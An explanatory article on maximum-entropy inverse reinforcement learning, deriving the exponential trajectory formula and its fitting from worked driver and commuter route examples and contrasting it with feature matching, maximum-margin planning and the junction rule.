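# Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning: inferring preferences from behaviour

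## What it takes to infer a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that infers what an agent was trying to achieve from a record of what it did. The agent may be a taxi driver, an animal or a person teaching a robot. The result is a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation, higher for the situations the agent prefers. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) developed the maximum-entropy version to model the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The method assumes that the probability of a course of behaviour rises exponentially with its total reward, and it looks for the reward function that makes the recorded behaviour most probable. It addresses difficulties that earlier researchers had run into, which are easiest to see in a small example.

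### A driver choosing roads

The standard vocabulary comes from the Markov decision process, a mathematical description of choices made in sequence. A state is the agent's current situation, such as the road segment a driver is on. An action is a choice available in that state, such as turning left at the next junction. The dynamics give the probability of each next state after an action. On a road map, a left turn from a given road leads to one particular street, but a driver who tries to change lanes in heavy traffic cannot be sure where the car will end up. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory, in the driving example, is one complete drive from origin to destination.

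A feature is a measured property of a state or step, such as minutes of travel. The simplest kind of reward multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results:

r(s) = θ · f(s) = θ₁f₁(s) + … + θₖfₖ(s)

Here f(s) is the list of k features of state s, and θ is the list of weights. A trajectory's score is the sum of the rewards along it. Suppose a driver can take any of three roads to the station, and only minutes and turns affect the score. Each minute lowers the score by one point.

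| Route | Minutes | Turns | Score if a turn costs 1 point | Score if a turn costs ¼ point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River road | 20 | 2 | −22 | −20.5 |
| Avenue | 18 | 6 | −24 | −19.5 |
| Back streets | 16 | 10 | −26 | −18.5 |

A driver who hates turning does best on the river road, and one who hardly minds does best in the back streets.

Long or endless tasks also need either a discount or a horizon. A discount γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, so with γ = 0.99 a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its full value. A horizon is a fixed number of steps after which rewards no longer count.

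Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward weights and finds the policy with the highest expected total reward. This works well in chess, where a win, a draw and a loss have obvious values, but less well where nobody can write the reward down. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, admit that they can drive competently but could not confidently specify a reward for driving well. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from behaviour. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, points out that its data consist of states, actions and next states, with no rewards.

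If the river road closes, a reward that penalises turns and minutes can still be used to rank the remaining roads. Copying the driver's past turns directly, without inferring a reward, would then be of little use.

### The inputs and their costs

Solving the inverse problem requires a set of states and actions, the dynamics, a form for the reward, demonstrations (trajectories from which to infer the reward), a discount or horizon, and a behavioural model (an assumed rule that turns a reward into behaviour).

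For road travel, the states and actions come from a digital map. Ziebart and colleagues' map of the Pittsburgh area had over 300,000 road segments and 900,000 transitions between them. Computation is the harder requirement, because most methods solve the forward problem again for every reward they try. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state that one sweep of the basic planning algorithm takes a number of operations proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states, unless the problem has some structure to exploit. Continuous quantities require far more computation, since even a robot arm with six joints, each measured on a scale of 100 positions, has a trillion states.

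The dynamics may come from a map, a simulator or statistics on past transitions, but the agent acts on its own beliefs about them. Economists usually assume "rational expectations", meaning that the agent's beliefs equal the true probabilities. If this assumption is false, the effects of mistaken beliefs are wrongly attributed to the reward. For example, a driver who has not heard that a bridge has reopened seems to dislike bridges.

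Researchers must use judgement to choose the form of the reward. Ziebart and colleagues described each route by 22 counts, covering road type, speed, number of lanes and kinds of turn. A reward that weights these counts cannot represent a consideration they leave out. A richer form needs more data. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, on Google Maps, fitted 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

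Demonstrations are often easy to record but take a lot of work to clean. Researchers almost never have a person's whole policy, but *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points to public datasets of cars driving on real roads. Ziebart and colleagues used data from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. They had to fit sparse GPS positions to the map and split the traces into about 13,000 trips, then discarded about 30% of those as too short, too circular or too noisy.

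Analysts commonly just pick the discount factor γ. This takes no effort, but the value may be wrong, and so may the assumption that people discount exponentially, by γ to the power t. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite a large body of behavioural research in which people's discounting does not follow this form.

The last requirement is a behavioural model, which describes how the agent's preferences produce its behaviour. In the simplest model, the agent always acts optimally; most others add some form of noise. Researchers can't get the behavioural model from a map or a log, and Skalse and Abate say that a complete account of how human preferences produce human behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science. In practice, researchers choose a simple rule and hope it is close enough.

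### From control theory to machine learning

The inverse problem is older than machine learning. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) posed it for automatic control, asking for all the performance indices for which a given control law is optimal. A control law is a fixed rule that turns measurements of a machine into commands. Kalman considered only linear systems with one control variable and quadratic losses, and he solved the problem completely for them. A stable law is optimal for some index of this kind exactly when a classical measure of its feedback, the "return difference", has an absolute value of at least one at every frequency. Kalman asked for all the indices and did not expect behaviour to identify just one.

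Economists studied the problem using data on people. In John Rust's 1987 bus-engine study, which *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) uses as a test case, a manager runs a fleet of buses whose maintenance costs rise with mileage. In each period the manager either pays for maintenance or pays a large fixed sum for a new engine. The mileages at which the manager replaces engines carry information about how the two costs compare. Managers do not always make the same choice at the same mileage, so Rust assumed that they also respond to passing considerations that the economist cannot see. Under this assumption, a choice that looks random to the economist is optimal given what the manager knows.

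This "structural estimation" is meant to predict behaviour under conditions that have never occurred. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, where taxes on new cars have long been among the highest in the world and have varied too little for anyone to learn from past changes. Economists there inferred car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the existing tax, then computed what would happen under different taxes. They found that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol would leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions.

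Ng and Russell (2000) brought the question to machine learning in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They had in mind both teaching skills to machines and finding out what natural systems optimise. They characterised the set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal, and found it too large to be of much use by itself. Economists and computer scientists worked on the question separately for years, although Kang shows that a standard model in one field is the same as a standard model in the other when their scales are matched.

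### Why behaviour does not settle the reward

If every state has a reward of zero, every trajectory scores zero and every policy is optimal, including the one the agent followed. The all-zero reward therefore makes any observed behaviour optimal. If that is the only requirement on the reward, the problem is ill-posed, because the data and the requirement do not determine a solution.

Simply ruling out zero does not help much. Suppose the driver always takes the river road because it is the best of the three routes. If each minute counts as one point against a route and each turn as c points, the river road beats the back streets when 20 + 2c < 16 + 10c, or c > ½. Comparing it with the avenue gives the same condition. However many times we observe the driver's habit, we can conclude only that the driver minds a turn more than an extra half minute of driving. We cannot tell whether the driver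 considers a turn as bad as an extra 40 seconds or an extra hour.

Ng and Russell proposed choosing, among the rewards that fit, one that separates the observed policy as widely as possible from the alternatives. This rules out the all-zero reward, which does not separate any policies. But they acknowledge that the method is a heuristic, and it can produce odd results. If the driver's two costs must be non-negative and add up to one, the widest gap between the river road and the other roads comes from putting all the weight on turns and none on minutes, even though nothing in the behaviour suggests that the driver is indifferent to time.

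### Matching features

Abbeel and Ng found a way to get something useful without identifying the reward. Write μ(π) for the expected features of a policy π: the average, over the trajectories it produces, of the discounted total of each feature. Because the reward is linear in the features, the weights come outside the average:

expected total reward of π = E[Σ γᵗ θ · f(sₜ)] = θ · E[Σ γᵗ f(sₜ)] = θ · μ(π)

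Two policies with the same expected features thus have the same expected reward, whatever θ may be. Near-equality is good enough. If the length of the vector θ is at most 1, and the learner's expected features lie within a distance ε of the expert's, then

|θ · μ(learner) − θ · μ(expert)| ≤ ‖θ‖ ‖μ(learner) − μ(expert)‖ ≤ ε

The learner can therefore do as well as the expert, to within ε, under the expert's own reward function, without identifying that function.

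Abbeel and Ng's algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy. It finds the weights under which the expert outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin, then computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the collection. It repeats these steps until the margin falls below ε. The result may be a mixture of policies, in which case the learner draws one at random at the start of a trajectory and follows it to the end.

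Abbeel and Ng also bound the number of demonstrations needed. With k features, and a permitted probability δ of failure, it suffices to have

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

The number of trajectories needed does not depend on the number of states, which makes working with features attractive, but it is still large. For 22 features, an error of one tenth of the maximum possible total and a 5% chance of failure, it is about 30,000. This is a worst-case guarantee, and less data was enough in practice. In a driving simulator, one of the researchers demonstrated five styles for two minutes each, including a "nasty" style of hitting as many cars as possible, and the algorithm reproduced each style recognisably. The evidence is qualitative, because there was no true reward to score the results against and a person picked the final policy by inspection.

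Matching the driver's average features may be enough for someone who wants a competent imitator, but not for someone who wants to know what the driver values. Abbeel and Ng say explicitly that their algorithm need not recover the true reward. Matching these averages also doesn't determine how the driver behaves. Suppose the driver takes the river road half the time and the back streets the other half. The averages are 18 minutes and 6 turns, exactly the figures for the avenue. A policy of always taking the avenue therefore matches the driver's features without ever using a road the driver took. Any policy that takes the avenue with some probability p and splits the remainder equally between the other two roads also matches them. All these policies earn the same reward, but the probability of taking the avenue can be anything from 0 to 1. Ziebart and colleagues objected that feature matching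 came with no rule for choosing among them.

### Maximum-margin planning

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, approached the matter from mobile robotics. Engineers were tuning by hand the costs (negative rewards) that a robot's planner attached to slopes, vegetation and obstacles, although they could easily have drawn the path they wanted. Ratliff and colleagues looked for weights under which the demonstrated path beats every alternative, and beats the worse alternatives by more. For every other path they required

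θ · f(demonstrated) + slack ≥ θ · f(other) + loss(other)

The loss measures how far the other path departs from the demonstrated one, for instance by counting the places it visits that the teacher did not. The slack allows violations, and the program minimises the total slack plus a penalty on large weights. Each round of learning runs an ordinary planner on the current costs, adjusted for the loss, and shifts the weights towards features that the teacher's path has more of than the planner's. The method works with any fast planner, so it can handle large maps. On one map, Ratliff and colleagues trained it with paths that kept to the road and then with paths that kept out of sight, and it produced the matching behaviour in a region not used for training.

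The requirement makes sense if the teacher is consistent. If the avenue is closed, the driver who alternates has two roads left, and each counts as a loss L against the other. The river road must then beat the back streets by L on the days the driver takes it, and the back streets must beat the river road by L on the other days. When these two conditions are added, the reward differences cancel, so the slacks must total at least 2L whatever the weights. Weights of zero achieve that minimum and incur no penalty for size, so the program returns the all-zero reward.

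Real demonstrations are rarely so evenly balanced, but Ziebart and colleagues argue that often no single reward makes the recorded behaviour both optimal and clearly better than every alternative, because people drive imperfectly and respond to things the map omits, such as roadworks. Maximum-margin planning can still predict routes in these conditions. In their test on taxi data, its predicted routes shared on average 75.3% of their distance with the routes the drivers took, against 72.4% for a rule that always predicts the fastest road, which is a modest gain for a complicated method. It also cannot assign probabilities to routes, which are needed to model an inconsistent driver. If each route instead has a probability that rises exponentially with its score, a driver who divides the week between two roads gives evidence that their scores are close.

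## Choosing the probability distribution over trajectories

For the driver who alternates between the river road and the back streets, feature matching doesn't determine the probability p of taking the avenue. It only requires that the other two roads split the remaining probability equally. Ziebart and colleagues chose p using a principle that the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957, which is to take the distribution with the highest entropy among all those that agree with the known facts.

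### Entropy

Entropy measures how unpredictable a distribution is. If a trajectory τ has probability P(τ), its "surprise" is −log P(τ), which is zero for a certainty and grows as the trajectory becomes rarer. Entropy is the average surprise:

H(P) = −Σ P(τ) log P(τ)

The sum runs over all possible trajectories, and the logarithms are natural. The entropy is 0 if the driver always takes the avenue and 0.69 if the driver never takes it. The entropy peaks at 1.10 when p = ⅓, so Jaynes's principle assigns each road a probability of ⅓. Any other value of p would make some road more likely than another without support from the averages.

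The driver in this example never took the avenue, but the model gives it a probability of one third. The model is fitted only to the averages, which don't show which roads the driver took.

### Deriving the exponential formula

Write f(τ) for the total of each feature along a trajectory, so that the trajectory's score is θ · f(τ), and write f̃ for the average of these totals over the demonstrations. *A Framework and Method for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) sets out the problem in this form:

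maximise −Σ P(τ) log P(τ)

subject to Σ P(τ) f(τ) = f̃ and Σ P(τ) = 1

The first constraint is Abbeel and Ng's feature matching, and the second makes P a probability distribution. The derivation below assumes that each action has only one possible outcome, as on a road map; random outcomes need a different treatment.

The standard tool for such problems is the Lagrange multiplier, an unknown number that multiplies a constraint so that the constraint can join the quantity to be maximised. Let θ hold one multiplier for each feature, and let λ be the multiplier for the second constraint:

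L = −Σ P(τ) log P(τ) + θ · (Σ P(τ) f(τ) − f̃) + λ (Σ P(τ) − 1)

At the maximum, the derivative of L with respect to each P(τ) is zero:

−log P(τ) − 1 + θ · f(τ) + λ = 0

Solving for P(τ) gives

P(τ) = exp(θ · f(τ)) × exp(λ − 1)

The second factor is the same for every trajectory. Since the probabilities must add up to one, it has to equal one divided by the sum of all the exponentials:

P(τ) = exp(θ · f(τ)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ · f(τ′))

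This is the central formula of the method. Z is the normalising sum, which physicists call the partition function.

The multipliers enforce the constraints, and *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes them as penalty weights. They also act as reward weights, because they multiply a trajectory's features in the resulting distribution. If the model's trips take longer on average than the driver's, the multiplier on minutes has to fall, which makes slow routes less probable. Fitting is the procedure for finding the right values.

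Entropy has a single peak, so the constraints determine one distribution, but more than one set of weights may produce it. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state that the formulation leads to unique reward parameters, but this is true only if the features vary independently across trajectories. For the alternating driver, weights of −1 per minute and −½ per turn give every road a score of −21, so each road has a probability of one third, as it would if both weights were zero.

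### Three routes to work

Suppose a commuter can choose between routes of 10, 12 and 14 minutes, and the weight is −0.5 per minute. The scores are −5, −6 and −7.

| Route | Score | exp(score) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | −5 | 0.00674 | 0.67 |
| 12 minutes | −6 | 0.00248 | 0.24 |
| 14 minutes | −7 | 0.00091 | 0.09 |

The exponentials add up to Z = 0.01013, and dividing each by Z gives the probabilities. Every two extra minutes divide a route's probability by e, or about 2.7. The probabilities depend only on differences in score, so routes of 60, 62 and 64 minutes would have the same three probabilities. The formula therefore implies that two extra minutes affect a commuter's choice as much on an hour-long trip as on a ten-minute one.

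The average trip under these probabilities lasts about 10.85 minutes. A commuter who never takes the 12-minute route can have the same average by taking the fastest route on 79% of days and the slowest on 21%. That distribution has an entropy of 0.52, compared with 0.83 for the one in the table. An analyst who knew only the average and maximised entropy would arrive at the table's probabilities and the weight of −0.5.

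### Energy and temperature

The formula has the same shape as the Boltzmann distribution, which gives the probability of finding a physical system in a state of energy E at temperature T:

P = exp(−E/T) / Z

A trajectory's energy is the negative of its score, so the 10-minute route has an energy of 5 and the 14-minute route an energy of 7. Low energy means high probability. Temperature controls how sharply probability falls as energy rises:

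| Temperature | 10 minutes | 12 minutes | 14 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 2 | 51% | 31% | 19% |
| 10 | 37% | 33% | 30% |

At temperatures near zero, the commuter almost always takes the best route, and at very high temperatures the choice is close to random. The derivation above omits T, which is equivalent to setting T = 1. This doesn't restrict the model, because a weight of −1 at temperature 2 gives the same probabilities as a weight of −0.5 at temperature 1. However, the size of a fitted weight therefore depends on both how much the commuter minds an extra minute and how consistently the commuter acts on that preference.

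### Trajectories and rewards

The formula defines a distribution over trajectories for one fixed set of reward weights, and the method fits a single set. Descriptions of the method are sometimes unclear about this. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, introduces it as a search for "a distribution over reward functions", but then derives a distribution over trajectories and picks the single weight vector that makes the data most probable.

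Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning is the approach that puts a distribution over rewards. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a prior, which gives the probability of each reward function before any behaviour comes in, and update it by Bayes' theorem:

P(reward | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | reward) × P(reward)

If an analyst considers weights of −0.5 and −1 equally likely and then sees the commuter take the 12-minute route, the first weight becomes about twice as probable as the second, because that route has a probability of 24% under the first weight and 12% under the second. Part of the confusion may arise because Ramachandran and Amir also use maximum entropy, but they use it to choose the prior.

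The two approaches are compatible, since the trajectory formula can serve as P(behaviour | reward). Ramachandran and Amir used a different exponential rule for that term, which gives different results.

### Whole routes or single junctions

Their rule applies the exponential to each action separately. With the temperature set to 1, it is

P(a | s) ∝ exp(Q*(s, a))

Here Q*(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. For a road map, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2009) write this in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control* as the score of the best route that begins with a given turn. At every junction, a driver following this rule compares the best continuation of each turn.

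Ziebart and colleagues show the difference with three equally good routes from A to B. One leaves A by its own road, and the other two share a road out of A before dividing. The trajectory formula gives each route a probability of one third. The junction rule gives each road out of A 50%, because their best continuations are equally good. It then splits the shared road's 50% equally at the fork, so each of those two routes gets 25%. If all three routes separate at once on the way back from B, the junction rule gives each a third, although the routes are no better or worse than before.

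The junction rule can even rank routes in the wrong order. Suppose the separate route takes one minute longer than the other two, with the weight still at −0.5 per minute. The junction rule gives the separate route 38% and the faster routes 31% each, so the slowest route is the most probable. The trajectory formula gives the separate route 23% and the faster routes 38% each.

This effect is called "label bias", a term Lafferty, McCallum and Pereira coined in *Conditional Random Fields* (2001) for programs that label sequences, for example by tagging words with parts of speech. In the programs they criticised, the probabilities of the transitions out of each state sum to one, so all the probability that reaches a state passes to its successors. They give the example of a model meant to tell "rib" from "rob". After the letter r, the model divides its probability between two branches, one for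 each word. Each branch has only one way forward, so it passes on all its probability whether the next letter is i or o, and the letter that distinguishes the words has no effect. *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL* (2020) explains that, for routes, label bias makes a trajectory's probability depend on how many branchings it meets.

A rule that chooses one junction at a time can still avoid the bias. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) replaces the value of the best continuation with a soft value, the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated scores of all continuations. If the three routes each score 0, the shared road, which leads to two of them, has a soft value of log(e⁰ + e⁰) = log 2, and the separate road has a value of 0. The exponential rule then gives the shared road probability ⅔ and the separate road ⅓, so each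 route again has probability ⅓. When outcomes are certain, a junction rule with soft values always gives the same probabilities as the trajectory formula.

The choice of rule affects what an analyst infers. If drivers use the three routes equally, an analyst who assumes the original junction rule will conclude that the separate route is worse by the equivalent of 1.4 minutes.

On the Pittsburgh taxi data, the trajectory formula predicted drivers' routes somewhat better than the junction rule. Its most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, against 77.3% for the junction rule, and it matched at least 90% of the distance on 53.0% of trips, against 50.4%. The average log probability of the drivers' actual routes was −6.85, against −7.91. Ziebart and colleagues report that all these differences are statistically significant. However, they fitted the trajectory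 formula within a fixed class of reasonably good paths. This restriction concentrates probability on plausible routes, so it may account for some of the gap in log probability.

### What maximum entropy guarantees

Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, give a more definite reason to prefer the maximum-entropy distribution than that it is "least committed". Suppose a forecaster who knows only the driver's average features announces a distribution q over routes, then receives a penalty of −log q(τ) when the driver takes route τ. This penalty, the log loss, is large when the forecaster gave the route a low probability. The maximum-entropy distribution has the lowest worst-case expected penalty, where the worst case is taken over all route distributions that match the known averages.

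Under the exponential formula, the penalty for a route is log Z − θ · f(τ). Its expected value depends only on the average features, so it is the same for every driver with those averages. For the commuter it is 0.83, whether the true probabilities are those in the table or 79%, 0% and 21%. Any other forecast has an expected penalty above 0.83 if the commuter follows the table, because expected log loss is lowest when the forecast matches the true probabilities. Its worst case is therefore also above 0.83.

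This guarantee concerns prediction, and Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey extend it to agents who gain information as they act. It does not establish that the weights are the driver's preferences. It also covers every distribution with the right averages, including ones that no driver would follow, so an analyst who knows more about drivers may do better by using that knowledge. Grünwald and Dawid take no side on whether the principle is sound, but they note that worst-case reasoning has its own problems and that maximum entropy can conflict with Bayesian updating.

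### The choice of features

*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out that every distribution of the exponential form is the maximum-entropy distribution for its own feature averages. An analyst therefore cannot use the principle to choose features, and different features lead to different predictions from the same record.

Suppose the driver from the opening example takes the avenue on one day in ten and splits the other days equally between the other two roads. The averages are still 18 minutes and 6 turns, so a model with only those two features still gives each road a probability of one third. If the avenue is the only road that passes a school, and the analyst adds "passes a school" as a feature, the model also has to match that feature's average of 0.1. It then gives the avenue 10% and each of the other roads 45%, as in the record. Leaving the feature out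 of the first model amounted to assuming that schools don't affect the driver's choice.

Some researchers keep the exponential formula but change the reward inside it. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes the reward from a distance between a state's features and the reward parameters, instead of the usual weighted sum of features. With this reward, the exponential formula no longer follows from matching average features, so it becomes an assumption that needs separate justification.

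### Counting near-copies

The formula also depends on what counts as a separate trajectory. If a map splits the commuter's 12-minute route into two near-copies, one on each side of a small park, each copy gets its own term in Z with the same weight as the original. The split gives the commuter nothing of value, but it doubles the route's total probability relative to every other route, raising its share from 24% to 39%.

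Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, tested this objection on people recruited online. Some participants chose between equally short paths to the left and right of an obstacle, and 47.5% went left. Others were shown two additional paths on the right, similar to the original right-hand path. If all the right-hand paths are equally attractive, the exponential formula predicts that the share going left will fall to 23%, but 41% went left. With only 37 people in the second group, that figure is imprecise, but its difference from 23% is statistically significant.

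Their alternative divides each trajectory's exponential by a measure of how many similar trajectories there are. It predicted that the share going left would stay at 47.5%, which is consistent with the result. The junction rule would predict the same if the right-hand paths share their first step. A rule that looks biased when the routes are truly different can predict better when they are nearly the same.

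Near-copies also distort inferences about rewards. A demonstration with many similar alternatives has a low probability even under the right reward, so the learner infers too little from it and too much from a demonstration with few. Bobu and colleagues simulated 1,200 sets of demonstrations from each model and found that inference worked best when the learner assumed the model that had produced the data. Correcting for similarity therefore improves inference if people choose as the corrected model predicts, but worsens it if they follow the plain exponential rule.

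The principle of maximum entropy cannot settle how to count. Snoswell and colleagues make the dependence explicit by minimising the divergence from a reference distribution q, which changes the formula to

P(τ) ∝ q(τ) exp(θ · f(τ))

If the reference distribution q is the same for every trajectory, the formula reduces to the original. If q gives each near-copy half the weight of an ordinary route, the doubling disappears. If q describes a driver who picks at random at every junction, Ziebart's three equally good routes get 50%, 25% and 25% again. Both this split and the equal one have maximum entropy relative to some reference, so the analyst has to choose the reference on other grounds.

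A related choice is which trajectories are possible. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula but drops any trajectory that enters a forbidden state, which raises the probability of all the others. Its algorithm searches for prohibitions that make the demonstrations more probable. In a small simulated grid, the algorithm correctly inferred that water was forbidden, but it also inferred that several ordinary squares were forbidden because no demonstrator had happened to visit them.

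### Luce's choice rule

Psychologists and economists reached the same formula from assumptions about how people choose. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed an axiom on which the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available. If someone picks tea over coffee two times in three, adding juice to the menu should leave the odds between tea and coffee at two to one. It follows, as Bobu and colleagues set out, that each option has a positive desirability v, and that

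P(option) = v(option) / Σ v(other options and itself)

Setting v = exp(reward) turns this into the exponential formula. The axiom does not require the exponential, but it is the natural choice if adding the same amount to every reward should leave the odds unchanged. Economists derive the same formula from Rust's model by assuming that the unseen considerations follow a particular bell-like curve, the extreme-value distribution.

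Luce's axiom leads to the duplicate problem because it requires that adding a second copy of the coffee leave the odds between tea and the first copy unchanged. Critics, including the economist Gérard Debreu in 1960, made this point long before anyone applied the formula to robots.

The two derivations support different interpretations of the weights. In Jaynes's version, the weights are the numbers that make a maximum-entropy forecast match the recorded averages, and they would exist even if the driver had no preferences. Luce's version rests on an assumption about how the person chooses, which experiments can test. An analyst needs an assumption of this kind to interpret a fitted weight of −0.5 as the driver's dislike of a minute's travel.

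## Fitting the reward weights to demonstrations

The commuter's weight of −0.5 per minute was an assumption. An analyst usually has only a record of trips and must estimate the weight from it. Ziebart and colleagues use maximum likelihood, a standard statistical method, to find the weights that make the recorded trips most probable.

### The log-likelihood and its gradient

If the n demonstrations are independent, the probability of the whole record is the product of their separate probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and dividing by n gives the average log-likelihood:

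L(θ) = (1/n) Σ log P(τᵢ) = θ · f̃ − log Z(θ)

The term θ · f̃ is the average score of the demonstrations. The term log Z rises when the weights give high scores to trajectories in general, so L is high only if the demonstrations score well compared with the alternatives.

To find the highest point of L, the analyst needs its gradient, which lists the slope of L with respect to each weight. The gradient of θ · f̃ is simply f̃. For log Z, the rule for differentiating a logarithm gives

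∇ log Z(θ) = ∇Z(θ) / Z(θ) = Σ f(τ) exp(θ · f(τ)) / Z(θ) = Σ P(τ) f(τ)

The last expression is the average of the features over the model's own distribution. The gradient of the log-likelihood is therefore

∇L(θ) = f̃ − Σ P(τ) f(τ)

or the observed average features minus the model's expected features. If the drivers cover more miles of interstate than the model does, the weight on interstate miles should go up.

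The gradient is zero where the likelihood is highest, so the model's feature averages match those in the demonstrations. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a driver whose trips in one month include 136.3 miles of interstate and 12 bridges. A fitted model should produce the same totals, on average, for the same origins and destinations. The exponential formula was derived from this same matching constraint, so maximum likelihood and maximum entropy give the same weights.

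The simplest fitting procedure starts with arbitrary weights, computes the expected features, moves each weight by a small multiple of the gap between the demonstrated and expected features, and repeats. Most of the computation goes into the expected features, because a real map has too many routes to list. Snoswell and colleagues pass the log-likelihood and its gradient to a standard optimiser, L-BFGS-B, which needs fewer steps because it estimates the log-likelihood's curvature from successive gradients.

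### Ten trips to work

Suppose the commuter makes ten trips, taking the 10-minute route five times, the 12-minute route four times and the 14-minute route once. The average trip lasts 11.2 minutes. With a weight of −0.5, the model's expected trip lasts only 10.85 minutes, so the model is too keen on fast routes and the weight must move towards zero. If each step adds 0.2 times the gap to the weight, the fit goes as follows:

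| Step | Weight per minute | Expected minutes | Observed minus expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −0.50 | 10.85 | 0.35 |
| 1 | −0.43 | 10.98 | 0.22 |
| 2 | −0.39 | 11.06 | 0.14 |
| 3 | −0.36 | 11.12 | 0.08 |
| Limit | −0.32 | 11.20 | 0 |

The weight settles near −0.32. The average now matches, but the shares of the individual routes don't:

| Route | Observed share | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
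| 10 minutes | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 12 minutes | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| 14 minutes | 0.10 | 0.15 |

A single weight can match only a single average. The model predicts that about three of the ten trips will use the 12-minute route, and the commuter used it for four, a difference that could easily be chance. If 1,000 trips split in the same proportions, the commuter would have used that route 400 times, compared with a predicted 292. Chance would not plausibly explain that difference, so the commuter would have to be responding to something other than travel time.

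Perhaps the 12-minute route passes a good bakery. If the analyst adds "passes the bakery" as a feature and fits again, the weight on minutes becomes −0.40 and the weight on the bakery is 0.58, so passing it is worth about 1.4 minutes of travel. The earlier model, which left the bakery out, made the commuter seem to mind each minute about a fifth less. But the new model has two adjustable weights for three routes, so it can reproduce any shares. Its perfect fit is not evidence that the bakery matters, and any other feature found only on the 12-minute route would fit just as well.

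### Why a linear reward has no false peaks

Gradient methods climb uphill, so they can get stuck on a minor peak if the function has several. The log-likelihood has no minor peaks when outcomes are certain and the reward is linear in the weights. Differentiating the gradient again gives

∇²L(θ) = −Cov(f)

where Cov(f) is the table of variances and covariances of the features under the model. For the commuter, this is just minus the variance of trip length. A variance is never negative, so L never curves upwards in any direction. A function of this kind is called concave, and any point where its gradient is zero is a highest point.

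An optimiser can also use the curvature to set its step size. At a weight of −0.5, the variance of trip length is 1.70. Dividing the gap of 0.35 by 1.70 gives a step of 0.21, which moves the weight to −0.29. A second step, calculated the same way, moves it to −0.32.

L may have more than one highest point. If some combination of features has the same total on every route, its variance is zero and L is flat in that direction. This is why more than one set of weights fitted the alternating driver.

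The junction rule used by Ramachandran and Amir lacks this guarantee. Ziebart and colleagues point out that fitting it by maximum likelihood is non-concave, so the result can depend on where the search starts. The trajectory formula can also lose the guarantee if actions have random outcomes or the reward is not linear in its parameters.

### Neural-network rewards

A neural network can learn a reward from raw measurements, without a person choosing how to combine them. The gradient is still the difference between an average over the demonstrations and an average over the model's distribution, but derivatives of the trajectory's total reward with respect to the network's parameters replace the features.

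The log-likelihood is usually no longer concave. For example, suppose a very small "network" computes the commuter's weight per minute as the product of two parameters, a and b. Both a = 0.32, b = −1 and a = −0.32, b = 1 give the best weight, −0.32. Halfway between them, at a = b = 0, the weight is zero and the fit is worse, which is impossible for a concave function. The gradient is also zero at that midpoint, because changing either parameter alone leaves the product at zero, so a gradient search that started there would not move.

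A non-linear reward also weakens the justification for the method. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that the model is then no longer the maximum-entropy solution to a feature-matching problem, although it seems to work well in practice.

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* that very wide networks largely avoid false peaks. For a network with one hidden layer of m units, they rewrite the likelihood problem in an equivalent form whose departure from concavity shrinks as 1/√m. A wide network's output is almost linear in its parameters near their random starting values, so fitting it resembles fitting a linear reward with very many random features. Their algorithm then approaches the best possible reward, but the guarantee is weak because the bound on the number of steps grows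 as 1/ε⁸, where ε is the permitted error. Halving ε multiplies the bound by 256.

The same researchers tested the algorithm on simulated robots, with one demonstration per task and networks of only 64 units per layer. A two-legged running robot scored 5,074, against 5,098 for the expert, and a four-legged one scored 4,920, against 5,926. Copying the expert's actions directly scored −2 and 760, respectively. The networks were far too narrow for the theorem to explain these results. The scores also measure the robots' performance, which is weaker evidence about whether the learned reward was the expert's.

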